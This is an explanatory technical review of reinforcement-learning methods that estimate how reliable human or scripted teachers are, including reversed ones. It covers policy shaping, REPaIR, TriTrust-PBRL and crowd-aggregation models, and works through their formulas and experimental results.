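Some tasks have their own reward, such as the score in a game or a sensor reading that shows whether a robot's gripper has grasped a cup. This reward may arrive too rarely to teach the task quickly, so a teacher's feedback is still useful. The learner can also compare the feedback with the reward, which can reveal that a teacher's answers are reversed when the answers alone would not.

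### Policy shaping

Many early methods for combining verdicts with a reward turned each verdict into points, such as +100 for "right" and −100 for "wrong", and someone had to tune the number of points for each task. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) instead treats a verdict as evidence about which action is best. Its algorithm, Advise, needs only one number to describe the teacher, the consistency $C$, which is the probability that a verdict is right (one minus the error rate).

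Before any feedback, an action has a 50% chance of being optimal. Each approval multiplies the odds by $C/(1-C)$ and each disapproval divides them by the same amount. If an action has received $d$ more approvals than disapprovals, the probability that it is optimal is

$$\frac{C^{d}}{C^{d}+(1-C)^{d}}.$$

With $d = 3$ and $C = 0.8$, the probability is 0.985. With $C = 0.5$, it stays at 0.5 no matter how many verdicts the teacher gives. With $C = 0.2$, it falls to 0.015, because approval from a teacher who is usually wrong is evidence against the action.

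The learner also estimates from its own rewards how likely each action is to be optimal. For each action, it multiplies this probability by the one based on the verdicts, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. For example, the probabilities for turning left and right might be 70% and 30% based on rewards, but 20% and 80% based on the verdicts. The products are 0.14 and 0.24, so the learner turns right 63% of the time.

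Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a scripted teacher on small versions of two video games, Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored it on a scale where 0 matches a learner with no teacher and 1 is the best possible result. With a perfect teacher who judged every action, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. The best of three methods that convert verdicts into points scored 0.58 and 0.16. When only 55% of the verdicts were right, Advise did about as well as a learner with no teacher, while one of the other methods fell to −2.87 in Pac-Man. The researchers had given Advise the true value of $C$, so it put little weight on these unreliable verdicts.

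### Trusting a reversed teacher

Suppose the learner assumes $C = 0.8$, but the true value is 0.2. If the teacher judges a bad action five times, the most likely result is four approvals and one disapproval, so $d = 3$. The learner calculates a 98.5% chance that the action is optimal, but using the true value of $C$ would give 1.5%.

The good action will typically receive one approval and four disapprovals. The learner's own experience must then favour it by more than 64 to 1 to outweigh the teacher's feedback. If experience gives the good action a 90% chance, the learner still picks the bad one 88% of the time. After ten typical verdicts on each action, the required odds rise to more than 4,096 to 1.

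Griffith and colleagues tested wrong estimates of $C$ only for a teacher who was right 80% of the time. An estimate of 0.55 made the feedback nearly useless, while an estimate of 1.0 sped up learning. They recommend the closest possible overestimate, but warn that overestimating can lead to worse behaviour when feedback is rare. The same advice could do serious harm with a reversed teacher if it put the estimate above one half.

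### Twenty-six people teach Pac-Man

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping with Human Teachers*, replaced the scripted teacher with 26 volunteers and set $C$ to 0.7 for all of them. The volunteers watched recorded games of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. They could also stay silent, which they did 30% of the time on average. The table shows the average score over 1,000 games for learners that used this feedback alongside the game's own reward.

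| Teacher | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Scripted teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

People did better than the scripted teacher, though Cederborg and colleagues had expected them to do worse. The scripted teacher compared each move with a single winning strategy and marked every departure as wrong, including moves that would also have won, whereas people recognised several good ways to play. The scripted teacher in CANDERE-COACH has the same limitation.

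Treating silence as approval improved the results, even with volunteers who had been told that silence meant "bad". But the recorded play was already much better than random, and approving every recorded action worked better than disapproving of every one, so the result doesn't prove that people meant their silence as approval.

These scores show that ordinary people can speed up policy shaping, but not that 0.7 was the right value for each person. Cederborg and colleagues also point out that someone who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. The formula counts each repetition as independent evidence, so its estimates become overconfident.

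### Estimating a trainer's consistency

Griffith and colleagues left estimating $C$ during learning to future work. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) uses the learner's experience of the reward to estimate a separate $C$ for each trainer.

1. From the rewards so far, the learner estimates how likely each action is to be optimal.
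2. It combines this estimate with the trainer's verdicts to get $P_1$, the probability that the action is optimal, and $P_0 = 1 - P_1$.
3. It calculates the share of the trainer's verdicts that were probably right.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new value of $C$ until the value settles, then adds the result to a running average for that trainer.

If the trainer has approved an action $h^+$ times and disapproved of it $h^-$ times, the calculation in step 3 is

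$$C = \frac{P_1 h^+ + P_0 h^-}{h^+ + h^-}.$$

This is an example of expectation–maximisation, a standard way of estimating two unknowns that depend on each other. Here the unknowns are which actions are good and how reliable the trainer is.

For instance, a trainer might approve an action twice and disapprove of it eight times, while the learner's rewards imply a 90% chance that the action is optimal. Starting from $C = 0.5$, the first round gives $(0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 8)/10 = 0.26$, and the next gives about 0.20. Because this estimate is below 0.5, the learner now treats the trainer's disapproval of an action as evidence in its favor.

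The reward breaks the tie between a reliable trainer and a reversed one. With two actions and rewards that favoured neither, the estimate would stay at 0.5. If the rewards so far had wrongly given the good action only a 10% chance, the estimate would settle near 0.8, and the reversed trainer would look reliable. To limit such early mistakes, Yamagata and colleagues give more weight to situations with many verdicts and large learned reward values. They acknowledge that this works only if those values start at or near zero.

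They tested the method on Pac-Man with eight scripted trainers, whose true consistencies ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Each trainer judged about one action in five. Averaged over 200 runs, all eight estimates converged on the true values, and the learner did better than both a learner that assumed a consistency of 0.8 for every trainer and one that had no trainers.

With a single trainer, learning was faster the further $C$ was from 0.5, and trainers at 0.2 and 0.8 were about equally useful. When Yamagata and colleagues instead fixed the assumed value at 0.8, performance suffered severely if that value was wrong.

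Yamagata and colleagues have not yet shown that this method works with people. It also averages each trainer's reliability over all situations, so a trainer who is right about corridors but wrong about corners gets one middling score. The researchers suggest estimating $C$ separately for groups of situations.

### REPaIR: trust for each action

REPaIR, a filter published a year earlier in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020), already evaluates feedback situation by situation. The paper gives the example of a person who doesn't understand a robot arm's joint limits. This person may give good advice in most positions but recommend impossible movements near those limits.

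Whenever the learner receives a verdict on an action, REPaIR records the total reward for that episode. It keeps only the highest total seen so far, $R_{\max}$, because a good action can occur in an episode that a later mistake ruins. It then places this record on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$x = \frac{R_{\max} - \text{lowest record}}{\text{highest record} - \text{lowest record}}.$$

The trust in an approval is $x$, and the trust in a disapproval is $1-x$. REPaIR keeps a verdict if its trust reaches an upper threshold, reverses it if its trust is at or below a lower threshold, and discards it otherwise. With policy shaping, the thresholds were 0.35 and 0.05.

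| Action's score $x$ | If the teacher approves | If the teacher disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | reverse | keep |
| 0.20 | discard | keep |
| 0.50 | keep | keep |
| 0.80 | keep | discard |
| 0.98 | keep | reverse |

The teacher determines the feedback the learner receives only in the middle of the scale, where the rewards are inconclusive. At either end, the learner receives the feedback that the rewards indicate, regardless of what the teacher gave.

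Kessler Faulkner and colleagues also added REPaIR to two versions of TAMER+RL, Knox and Stone's combination of human feedback and reward. For one version, they set the thresholds at 0.85 and 0.05, which reverses the pattern in the middle of the table. The filter then discards every verdict on an action that scores between 0.15 and 0.85, so the teacher has no influence where the rewards are least informative.

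### How REPaIR performed

In the simulated task, the learner had to place four objects in one bin and two in another, then end the task. It earned 100 points for ending correctly, lost 10 for ending too early or with the wrong contents, and lost 1 for every other move. The scripted teacher gave correct feedback in a randomly chosen share of states and wrong feedback in the rest, so at 0% its feedback was wrong in every state.

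Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested policy shaping combined with REPaIR, with $C$ fixed at 0.8, against ordinary policy shaping at ten values of $C$ from 0.01 to 0.99. The table shows how many of these ten versions REPaIR beat.

| States with correct feedback | REPaIR better | No significant difference | REPaIR worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 20% | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 40% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
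| 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 100% | 6 | 1 | 3 |

REPaIR had its clearest advantage when the teacher was right in 40% of states, a case that no single value of $C$ describes well. With a completely reversed teacher, it lost to four of the ten versions. These were probably the versions with $C$ below 0.5, which reverse every verdict from the start, while REPaIR has to collect rewards before it can reverse any.

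The paper's main claim is that REPaIR matched or improved performance at every tested feedback level for policy shaping and at 83% of them for each version of TAMER+RL. A level counts toward these figures if REPaIR did at least as well as most of the ten trust settings. This is a sensible test for a designer who knows nothing about the teacher, but REPaIR gets credit for beating settings that few designers would choose, such as near-total distrust of a perfect teacher. With perfect feedback, REPaIR did worse than half of the settings for one version of TAMER+RL and 60% of the settings for the other.

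A learner with no teacher is a harder baseline to beat. Policy shaping with REPaIR outperformed it when feedback was correct in at least 60% of states. One version of TAMER+RL did too, while the other needed at least 80%. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues report no advantage at lower levels. REPaIR can reduce the harm from a mostly wrong teacher, but the experiment doesn't show that it can make such a teacher useful, whereas Yamagata and colleagues' method did so in Pac-Man.

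REPaIR was also tested on a robot arm that had to find and grasp a cup on a table divided into a four-by-four grid. The teacher was a camera system that approved when the gripper seemed to move closer to the cup. But the gripper completely blocked the camera's view in 25% of positions and partly blocked it in another 12.5%. The reward came from a different sensor, which detected whether something had stopped the gripper from closing fully, so the camera's mistakes didn't affect it.

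Over 40 attempts, the robot's total score, measured as the area under its learning curve, averaged 1,788 with REPaIR. Ordinary policy shaping averaged 1,680 with $C = 0.8$ and 1,027 with $C = 0.2$. Each version had only five runs and the differences weren't statistically significant ($p = 0.44$), so the trial shows that REPaIR can run on a real robot but not that it works better there.

### CLEAR and other later methods

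*Using Learning Curve Predictions to Learn from Incorrect Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, 2023) tested a later filter, CLEAR, with human teachers. CLEAR judges whether feedback is correct from the learning curve, which tracks the learner's reward during training, and needs no advance estimate of a teacher's skill. REPaIR instead uses the best episode in which each action occurred.

In the human study, CLEAR raised the share of correct feedback from 57.5% to 65%. This doubled the average signal per verdict from 0.15 to 0.30, on a scale where a perfect teacher gives 1, though more than a third of the feedback was still wrong. In every case tested, learners with CLEAR did at least as well as learners without teachers, an important safeguard when nobody knows how good the teacher is.

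The starting figure also shows the risk of assuming a fixed reliability. A policy-shaping learner that assumed 70%, as Cederborg and colleagues' did, would multiply the odds by 2.3 for each approval, when the correct factor for teachers who are right 57.5% of the time is 1.35.

Advise, Yamagata and colleagues' method and REPaIR all keep separate records for a limited number of situations, which isn't practical for a robot whose joints can take any angle. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz instead train a neural network to generalise from verdicts in similar situations. They treat each verdict as a noisy sign of the action's true quality, which is unknown. In simulation, their method matched or beat the alternatives on average over several settings.

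*The BASIL technique* (Watson, 2023) models feedback as an estimate of an action's value plus a bias with unknown parameters. For example, a trainer might tend to score every action two points too low. In tests with human trainers and a distorted scripted one, the method learned quickly when the bias followed a normal distribution and had some resistance to other distortions. A constant shift is a milder problem than a reversal, though, because it preserves the order of the scores.

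Some filters for human ratings use only the feedback itself. *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (2023) found that people were inconsistent even when judging a robot reaching for and pressing a button. The paper introduces STEADY, which models a teacher's numerical scores as coming from several distributions and rescales them. This can correct for a teacher whose idea of "7 out of 10" drifts, but not for one who consistently gives worse behavior higher scores.

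### When the reward is a poor check

A sparse reward can mislead a filter before the learner's first success. In REPaIR's bin task, ending the task immediately loses 10 points, while 100 aimless moves lose about 110. Until the learner fills the bins correctly, giving up is its best result, with a score of $x = 1$. A teacher who rightly disapproves of giving up gets a trust of 0, and REPaIR turns the disapproval into approval. After the first success, which earns up to 94 points, the score for giving up falls to about 0.49, and REPaIR stops reversing the disapproval.

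Luck can cause a longer-lasting error, because REPaIR never lowers its records. If Pac-Man runs towards a ghost and the ghost happens to turn away, REPaIR keeps the high total for that move even if the move is fatal every other time. The bin task has no such randomness, so the simulations don't test for this error.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues note that a learner cannot reliably judge whether feedback is correct until it has learned the task, and by then it no longer needs to correct the feedback. So a filter has to work with partial knowledge of the task, while the teacher can still help.

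The reward can also be wrong. Suppose a robot earns points for clearing a table quickly but loses none for breaking glasses. A person who objects when the robot sweeps everything into a box will seem unreliable, because sweeping earns a high total. REPaIR could reverse the objection and train the robot to sweep more often. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues state that REPaIR requires a correct reward function, and cite earlier work showing that a learner can't recover from a corrupted reward without additional information.

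A conflict between teacher and reward shows only that at least one of them is wrong. The robotics laboratory at UT Austin describes a robot's own exploration and human feedback as sources that can confirm each other, but REPaIR only checks the feedback against the reward. Yamagata and colleagues suggest that if a trainer's estimated consistency is low, the people in charge should investigate both the trainer and the reward function, then correct whichever is at fault.

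Many tasks that people teach by preference have no reward of their own to check a teacher against, so the best remaining outside evidence may come from other teachers.

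## Several teachers, some of them reversed: TriTrust-PBRL

If two teachers usually agree and a third usually contradicts them both, the third teacher's answers are probably reversed. Hosseini and colleagues apply this reasoning to preference-based reinforcement learning (PBRL) in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns a trust value for each teacher alongside the reward model and reverses the answers of any teacher whose trust value is negative.

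### What agreement reveals

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl answer the same long list of two-choice questions and make their mistakes independently. Anna is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Carl 20%. Nobody has an answer key, but anyone can count how often each pair agrees.

| Pair | Agree | Share of agreements minus share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | 74% | 0.48 |
| Anna and Carl | 26% | −0.48 |
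| Ben and Carl | 32% | −0.36 |

Their average signals ($1-2\varepsilon$ for an error rate of $\varepsilon$) are 0.8 for Anna, 0.6 for Ben and −0.6 for Carl. Each number in the last column is the product of two of these signals. The square of Anna's signal is therefore $0.48 \times (-0.48) / (-0.36) = 0.64$, so her signal is either 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, Anna, Ben and Carl are right 90%, 80% and 20% of the time; if it is −0.8, 10%, 20% and 80% of the time.

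Both solutions fit the counts perfectly. Labels from three teachers show which teachers tend to agree, so the only remaining question is which side is reversed. If we assume that most teachers are usually right, the solution must be the one in which Anna and Ben are usually right. Labels from one teacher can't show whether that teacher is reversed, and two teachers aren't enough either, because a single agreement rate can't determine two error rates.

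### From patient records to paid comparisons

Statisticians studied this problem long before it arose in machine learning. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied patient records, in which different observers may note different answers to the same question. Their model uses expectation–maximisation to estimate the true answers and each observer's error rates together, even when nobody knows the true answers. They call the procedure "slow but sure". Yamagata and colleagues later applied expectation–maximisation to trainers.

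Cheap online labour later made the problem common in computer vision. *Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009) presents GLAD, a model for image labels from workers of unknown expertise, some of whom may be trying to mislead. In GLAD, expertise is positive for reliable workers, zero for workers who guess, and negative for workers who are systematically wrong. The model also allows for some images being harder to label than others.

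Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, extended the idea to preferences. Their algorithm, Crowd-BT, ranks a fixed list of items, such as search results, from workers' comparisons. Each worker $k$ has a probability $\eta_k$ of agreeing with the true preference, and each item $i$ has a score $s_i$. The probability that worker $k$ prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is

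$$\eta_k\,\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} + (1-\eta_k)\,\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}.$$

With $\eta_k = 1$, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. With $\eta_k = 0.5$, the probability is 50% whatever the scores are, so the worker's answers have no effect on the ranking. With $\eta_k = 0$, each answer counts as the opposite answer from a perfect worker. Crowd-BT can therefore ignore answers from people who click at random and reverse answers from people who have misread the instructions, whereas many earlier methods treated both groups as poor workers.

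Chen and colleagues also had to choose between the two mirror-image solutions. They start every worker at $\eta_k = 1$ and fit the scores first, assuming most workers are good. If most workers might be bad, they suggest starting from each worker's results on a few gold questions.

### One trust value per teacher

Crowd-BT scores a fixed list of items, but a robot keeps producing new behaviour. TriTrust-PBRL therefore replaces the item scores with a reward model, which can score behaviour that no teacher has seen. It uses the same formula as in the case of a single teacher, but with a separate reliability number $\alpha_k$ for each teacher $k$:

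$$P_k[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k\,(R(\sigma^1)-R(\sigma^0))}}.$$

This number is the trust value, and all teachers share the reward model $R$. If the first segment scores 2 points more than the other, a teacher with a trust of 1 should choose it 88% of the time, one with a trust of 0 should choose it half the time, and one with a trust of −1 should choose it 12% of the time.

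The two formulas give different error rates on easy questions. When the better item leads by 6 points, a Crowd-BT worker with $\eta_k = 0.9$ still errs about 10% of the time, much like B-Pref's mistake teacher. A TriTrust-PBRL teacher with a trust of 1 errs on 0.2% of such pairs, as B-Pref's stochastic teacher would.

Hosseini and colleagues add the trust values to PEBBLE and leave the rest of its loop unchanged. The program needs a record of which teacher gave each answer, but no other information about the teachers.

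### How the trust values move

Training adjusts each trust value to make that teacher's answers more probable. Let $\Delta R$ be the first segment's score minus the second's, let $y$ be 1 if the teacher chose the first segment and 0 otherwise, and let $\sigma$ be the logistic function. The gradient of the loss is then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_k} = \sum \big[\sigma(\alpha_k\,\Delta R)-y\big]\,\Delta R,$$

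where the sum runs over teacher $k$'s comparisons. Training moves the trust value in the opposite direction to the gradient. The table shows the effect of one comparison with $\Delta R = 2$.

| Current trust | Teacher chooses | Gradient | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | higher-scoring segment | (0.50 − 1) × 2 = −1.00 | rises |
| 0 | lower-scoring segment | (0.50 − 0) × 2 = 1.00 | falls |
| 0.5 | higher-scoring segment | (0.73 − 1) × 2 = −0.54 | rises |
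| 0.5 | lower-scoring segment | (0.73 − 0) × 2 = 1.46 | falls |

A teacher who keeps choosing the higher-scoring segment gains trust, and one who keeps choosing the lower-scoring segment ends up with negative trust. For a teacher who guesses, the gradients from the two choices cancel when trust is 0. At a trust of 0.5 they average 0.46, which lowers trust towards zero, and at −0.5 they average −0.46, which raises it towards zero.

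This calculation holds the reward model fixed. In training, the reward model changes along with the trust values, and each step uses a random batch of answers, so a guesser's trust is not guaranteed to settle at exactly zero. The gradient also measures agreement with the current reward model, not with the truth. If the reward model has learned the task backwards, reliable teachers lose trust and reversed ones gain it.

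### Keeping the updates stable

Doubling every trust value and halving every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the predictions alone don't determine the scale of either. To fix the scale, the program applies $\tanh$ to each trust value, which puts it between −1 and 1, and then divides by the largest absolute value among the teachers. The teacher whose trust value is furthest from zero therefore always ends up at 1 or −1.

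A teacher who guesses can still do damage before their trust shrinks, so the program also weights each teacher's comparisons by the size of their trust relative to the average. The table shows invented values for four teachers.

| Teacher | Trust after $\tanh$ | Divided by the largest | Weight | Trust × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.8 | 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Reliable | 0.8 | 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
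| Guessing | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Reversed | −0.8 | −1 | 1.28 | −1.28 |

The last column determines how strongly a teacher's answers push the reward model, and in which direction. The weight reduces the guesser's influence from an eighth of a reliable teacher's to a sixty-fourth. The reversed teacher keeps full influence, but in the opposite direction.

Finally, the program holds the trust values fixed when it adjusts the reward model, and holds the scores fixed when it adjusts the trust values. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by shrinking the weight of any teacher whose answers were hard to fit.

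### Why the reward model starts at zero

Training has to start in the right direction because the reward model and the teachers' trust values depend on each other. Hosseini and colleagues set the last layer of the reward network to zero, so every segment starts with the same score, and give every teacher the same small positive trust, 0.01. Dividing each trust by the largest makes them all start at 1.

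In the first step, all the score differences are zero, so no teacher appears to agree or disagree with the reward model, and the trust values don't change. The reward model does change, because each answer updates it with equal strength. If three teachers are always right and one is always wrong, the reversed teacher cancels out one of the others, leaving half of the full signal in the right direction. Once the scores even roughly match the true ranking, the trust values begin to separate. The reversed teacher's trust falls below zero, and from then on their answers update the reward model in the same direction as everyone else's.

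Starting every teacher at the same positive value builds in the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer can't learn from behaviour. If every teacher started at −0.01 instead, the same procedure would reverse all the answers in the first step and follow the minority.

### What the labels determine and what they leave open

Hosseini and colleagues prove how much a program can learn from the teachers' answers even in the best case, when it knows the exact probability of each teacher's answer to each question that teacher judged. The theorem has two conditions.

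1. Comparisons link all the segments, directly or through other segments. Only comparisons by teachers with non-zero trust count.
2. Shared comparisons link all the teachers with non-zero trust, directly or through other teachers. Two teachers share a comparison if both have judged the same pair and its segments differ in reward.

If both hold, any two explanations $(R,\alpha)$ and $(R',\alpha')$ that give the same probabilities satisfy

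$$R' = aR + b \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha_k' = \frac{\alpha_k}{a}$$

for some constants $a \ne 0$ and $b$. The constant $b$ adds the same amount to every total and changes no comparison. A positive $a$ only changes the units. Fixing the largest trust at 1 or −1 leaves $a = 1$ or $a = -1$, so the one remaining uncertainty that matters is whether the entire solution is upside down.

The proof relies on the probabilities depending only on the product of trust and score difference. One teacher's answers therefore determine the score differences on that teacher's pairs up to an unknown factor, which may be negative. If two teachers have judged the same pair, their factors must match.

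An example shows why the overlap is necessary. Suppose Anna prefers clip 2 to clip 1, and Ben prefers clip 3 to clip 2. Clip 3 is the best of the three if both teachers are reliable, but worse than clip 2 if Ben is reversed. We can't tell which is true from Anna's answer, even though both comparisons include clip 2. If Ben had also compared clips 1 and 2, we could check whether he agreed with Anna, and so whether one of them is reversed relative to the other.

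In all of Hosseini and colleagues' experiments, however, the teachers judge separate sets of pairs, as paid workers often do to save money, and the theorem doesn't cover that arrangement. The shared network connects the teachers, because adjusting it to fit Anna's answers also changes the scores of clips that only Ben has judged. This works if good behaviour looks similar in both sets of clips, but it could fail if one teacher sees only walking and another only climbing.

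Asking different teachers a few of the same questions would be a safeguard that takes little effort. Five shared questions would usually show that two fairly consistent teachers tend to give opposite answers, just as five repeated questions usually show that a teacher has switched.

### Tests without a robot

Hosseini and colleagues first tested trust learning by itself, without a robot. They generated 500 artificial sequences of 50 steps, gave each a true reward from a hidden formula, and had scripted teachers each compare 256 pairs. A reliable teacher had a true trust of 1, a guessing teacher 0 and a reversed teacher −1. If the rewards are roughly normally distributed, a reliable teacher in this test is right only about 72% of the time.

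The table shows how often the learned reward pointed in the correct direction (a correlation above 0.5 with the true reward) in 200 runs of each mixture.

| Teachers | Scores start at zero | Scores start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

When the scores started at zero, the program always followed whichever group of teachers was larger, reliable or reversed. With three reliable teachers and one reversed, trust values averaged 0.84 for the reliable teachers and −0.84 for the reversed one. When the starting scores differed by as much as an untrained network usually produces, the program still learned the correct direction in at least 92% of runs for each mixture with more reliable than reversed teachers. When the starting scores were large and random, the trust values adapted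 to the network's initial ranking before the teachers' answers could correct it.

The next experiment covered all 66 possible mixtures of ten teachers, with 100 runs of each. Whenever reliable teachers outnumbered reversed ones, starting from zero led to the correct direction in about 99% of runs, compared with about 57% for the large random start. When the two groups were equal in number, results were close to chance, and when reversed teachers outnumbered reliable ones, the learned reward pointed the wrong way.

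Hosseini and colleagues call this requirement the reliable-majority condition. A group can meet it even if fewer than half of its teachers are reliable, because teachers who guess have little effect on the result. For example, a group with four reliable teachers, two reversed teachers and four who guess meets the condition. However, many guessing teachers can make the result less clear when there are nearly as many reversed teachers as reliable ones.

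But counting teachers works only because the teachers in each test gave the same number of answers and the reversed ones were never more consistent than the reliable ones. Suppose three teachers are right 60% of the time and a fourth is wrong 90% of the time. The three contribute a signal of 0.2 each and the fourth contributes −0.8. The total is −0.2, so the first step goes in the wrong direction despite the three-to-one majority. A reversed teacher who answers far more questions than the others could have the same effect.

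### Teachers who reverse only sometimes

Hosseini and colleagues also weakened the reversed teacher in the group of four. When the true trust was −0.5 or −0.25, the learned trust was still negative but closer to zero. In another version, the fourth teacher reversed each preference with a fixed probability and otherwise answered like a reliable teacher. The program learned the correct direction in every run, but it didn't recover what this teacher knew. The learned trust was about zero when the probability was 50% and slightly positive when it was 25%.

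The program is right to ignore a teacher who reverses half of their answers at random, because those answers provide no information. If a teacher reverses only their answers about stairs, every answer is useful to someone who knows the rule, but a single trust value averages the reversed answers with the correct ones. If stairs appear in half the questions, the program ignores this teacher too. If they appear in a tenth, it trusts the teacher and accepts the wrong answers about stairs.

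### Tests on simulated robots

In the main control experiments, Hosseini and colleagues used four scripted teachers, three reliable and one reversed, and ran each method with ten random seeds. On Sweep-Into, in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL reached a final success rate of about 85%, RIME reached roughly half that, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. A learner given the true reward reached 100%. On Cheetah-Run, TriTrust-PBRL earned about 800 points, while RIME, the best of the other three, earned at most 570. TriTrust-PBRL also kept a high success rate at opening a door, where PEBBLE did badly.

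These comparisons need some care, because RIME and MCP weren't designed for this setting. They look for individual bad labels and don't use who gave them. But if the program assigns questions to teachers at random, one fully reversed teacher among four affects RIME's labels much like uniform noise at 25%, which is within the range its designers tested. The results therefore suggest that knowing who answered helps a lot, even when a learner could filter the same labels one by one.

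When Hosseini and colleagues replaced the reversed teacher with one who guessed, every method learned Sweep-Into and TriTrust-PBRL's lead shrank. A guessing teacher is wrong half as often as a reversed one, and its answers contain little useful information for TriTrust-PBRL to recover.

Another experiment, with five teachers and a two-legged walking robot, compared reversed teachers with teachers who guessed. With 500 answers from two reliable teachers and three guessers, the robot earned 263 points. When a reversed teacher replaced one guesser, the robot earned 533, a gain of 270. The robot did better with the reversed teacher in three of four such comparisons, and by an average of 98 points over all four. Without the 270-point gain, the average is only about 41 points, and each result rests on five runs. By 3,000 answers the advantage had disappeared.

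Hosseini and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered, using the same robot with two reliable teachers, two guessers and one reversed teacher. The full version earned about 950 points. Without the extra weights that suppress guessers, it levelled off at about 550. Another version replaced the trust values with each teacher's probability of answering correctly, as in Dawid and Skene's model and Crowd-BT. That version can also represent all three kinds of teacher, but it learned more slowly, reached about 850 and later dropped to about 700. On this task, the older idea came fairly close to the full method, and the details of training accounted for much of the difference.

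Every teacher in these experiments was a program with a fixed way of answering. The experiments therefore can't show how often groups of people include someone who consistently gives reversed answers, or whether such a person would keep doing so for hundreds of questions.

### When everyone answers every question

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) gives every question to every teacher and combines the answers into one label before training the reward model. It measures how the teachers' answers vary together, as in the example of Anna, Ben and Carl, and calculates each teacher's weight from the whole table of agreements (using the leading eigenvector of the answers' covariance matrix). The label is the clip with the larger weighted vote. If two teachers with weights of 0.6 choose the first clip and three with weights of 0.2 choose the second, the first clip wins by 1.2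 to 0.6. A vote from a teacher with a negative weight counts towards the clip they rejected.

Chhan and colleagues simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 teachers, most of whom erred between 15% and 40% of the time. The weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority in about 90% of the crowds, usually by less than four percentage points, and was almost always more accurate than the best individual teacher. The gain over a simple majority was larger when the teachers differed more in reliability. In one crowd where the weighted vote was about four points more accurate, it also produced better robots on all three tasks. In a crowd where the two votes were about equally accurate, it helped very little.

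Comparing teachers directly makes their reliability easier to estimate but requires more answers. With 15 teachers, Crowd-PrefRL needs 15,000 answers to produce 1,000 labels, whereas TriTrust-PBRL needs 1,000. Crowd-PrefRL makes nearly the same assumption about the group as TriTrust-PBRL, requiring a majority of the teachers to have the intended goal in mind.

### Several trainers who give verdicts

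*MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) combines trainers' good-or-bad verdicts on single actions. Each trainer starts with a trust of 0.5. If the evidence for a trainer adds up to $p$ and the evidence against them to $n$, their trust is $(p+1)/(p+n+2)$, so 8 points for and 2 against give 0.75. The evidence comes from whether the trainer agrees with the group's decisions, because the learner has no reward to check the verdicts against.

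Suppose a trainer with a trust of 0.8 approves of an action, and two others, with trusts of 0.6 and 0.3, disapprove. In a vote weighted by trust, approval gets 47% of the total. If each trust is instead treated as the probability that the trainer is right, Bayes' rule gives an 86% probability that the action is good. This figure is higher partly because the third trainer is usually wrong, so their disapproval counts in the action's favour. MTIRL relies mainly on the weighted vote at first and moves towards Bayes' rule as evidence builds up. A close decision adds little evidence for or against any trainer, and makes the program more likely to ask about the same action again.

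On a ten-by-ten grid, a learner with five simulated trainers who were right 70% of the time on average came about 90% of the way to the best solution. A learner with a single trainer came about 70% of the way. Asking for new verdicts after every action took about ten times as much feedback as asking again only about doubtful ones, and gave no better results.

MTIRL assumes that more than half of the trainers do better than chance. If most of them shared a mistake, the group's decision would be wrong, and each wrong decision would lower the trust in the trainers who had disagreed.

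### Choosing whom to ask

The methods so far use whatever answers they are given. A designer who can choose among teachers might prefer a few answers from an expensive expert to many from cheap novices. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that decides at each step whether to act or to pay a particular teacher for a comparison. In the simplest example, one lever produces apples, worth 8 points each, and another produces bananas, worth 2 each, but the learner never sees the points. It gives up one turn to ask an expert which fruit is better, and pulls the apple lever from then on. Learners that planned their questions this way did better than learners with a fixed period for asking.

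Each teacher has a rationality constant $\beta$, as in B-Pref, and a price. A test on recommending research papers includes professors with constants of 0, 0.01 and 50. When one paper is worth 8 points and another 1, the first professor picks the better one half the time, the second 52% of the time and the third practically always. The most rational teacher isn't always the most informative. A teacher with $\beta = 50$ would choose 8 points over 7 as reliably as 8 over 2. A teacher with $\beta = 1$ would choose the 8 points 73% of the time in the first case and 99.8% in the second, so repeated answers would show how large the gap is.

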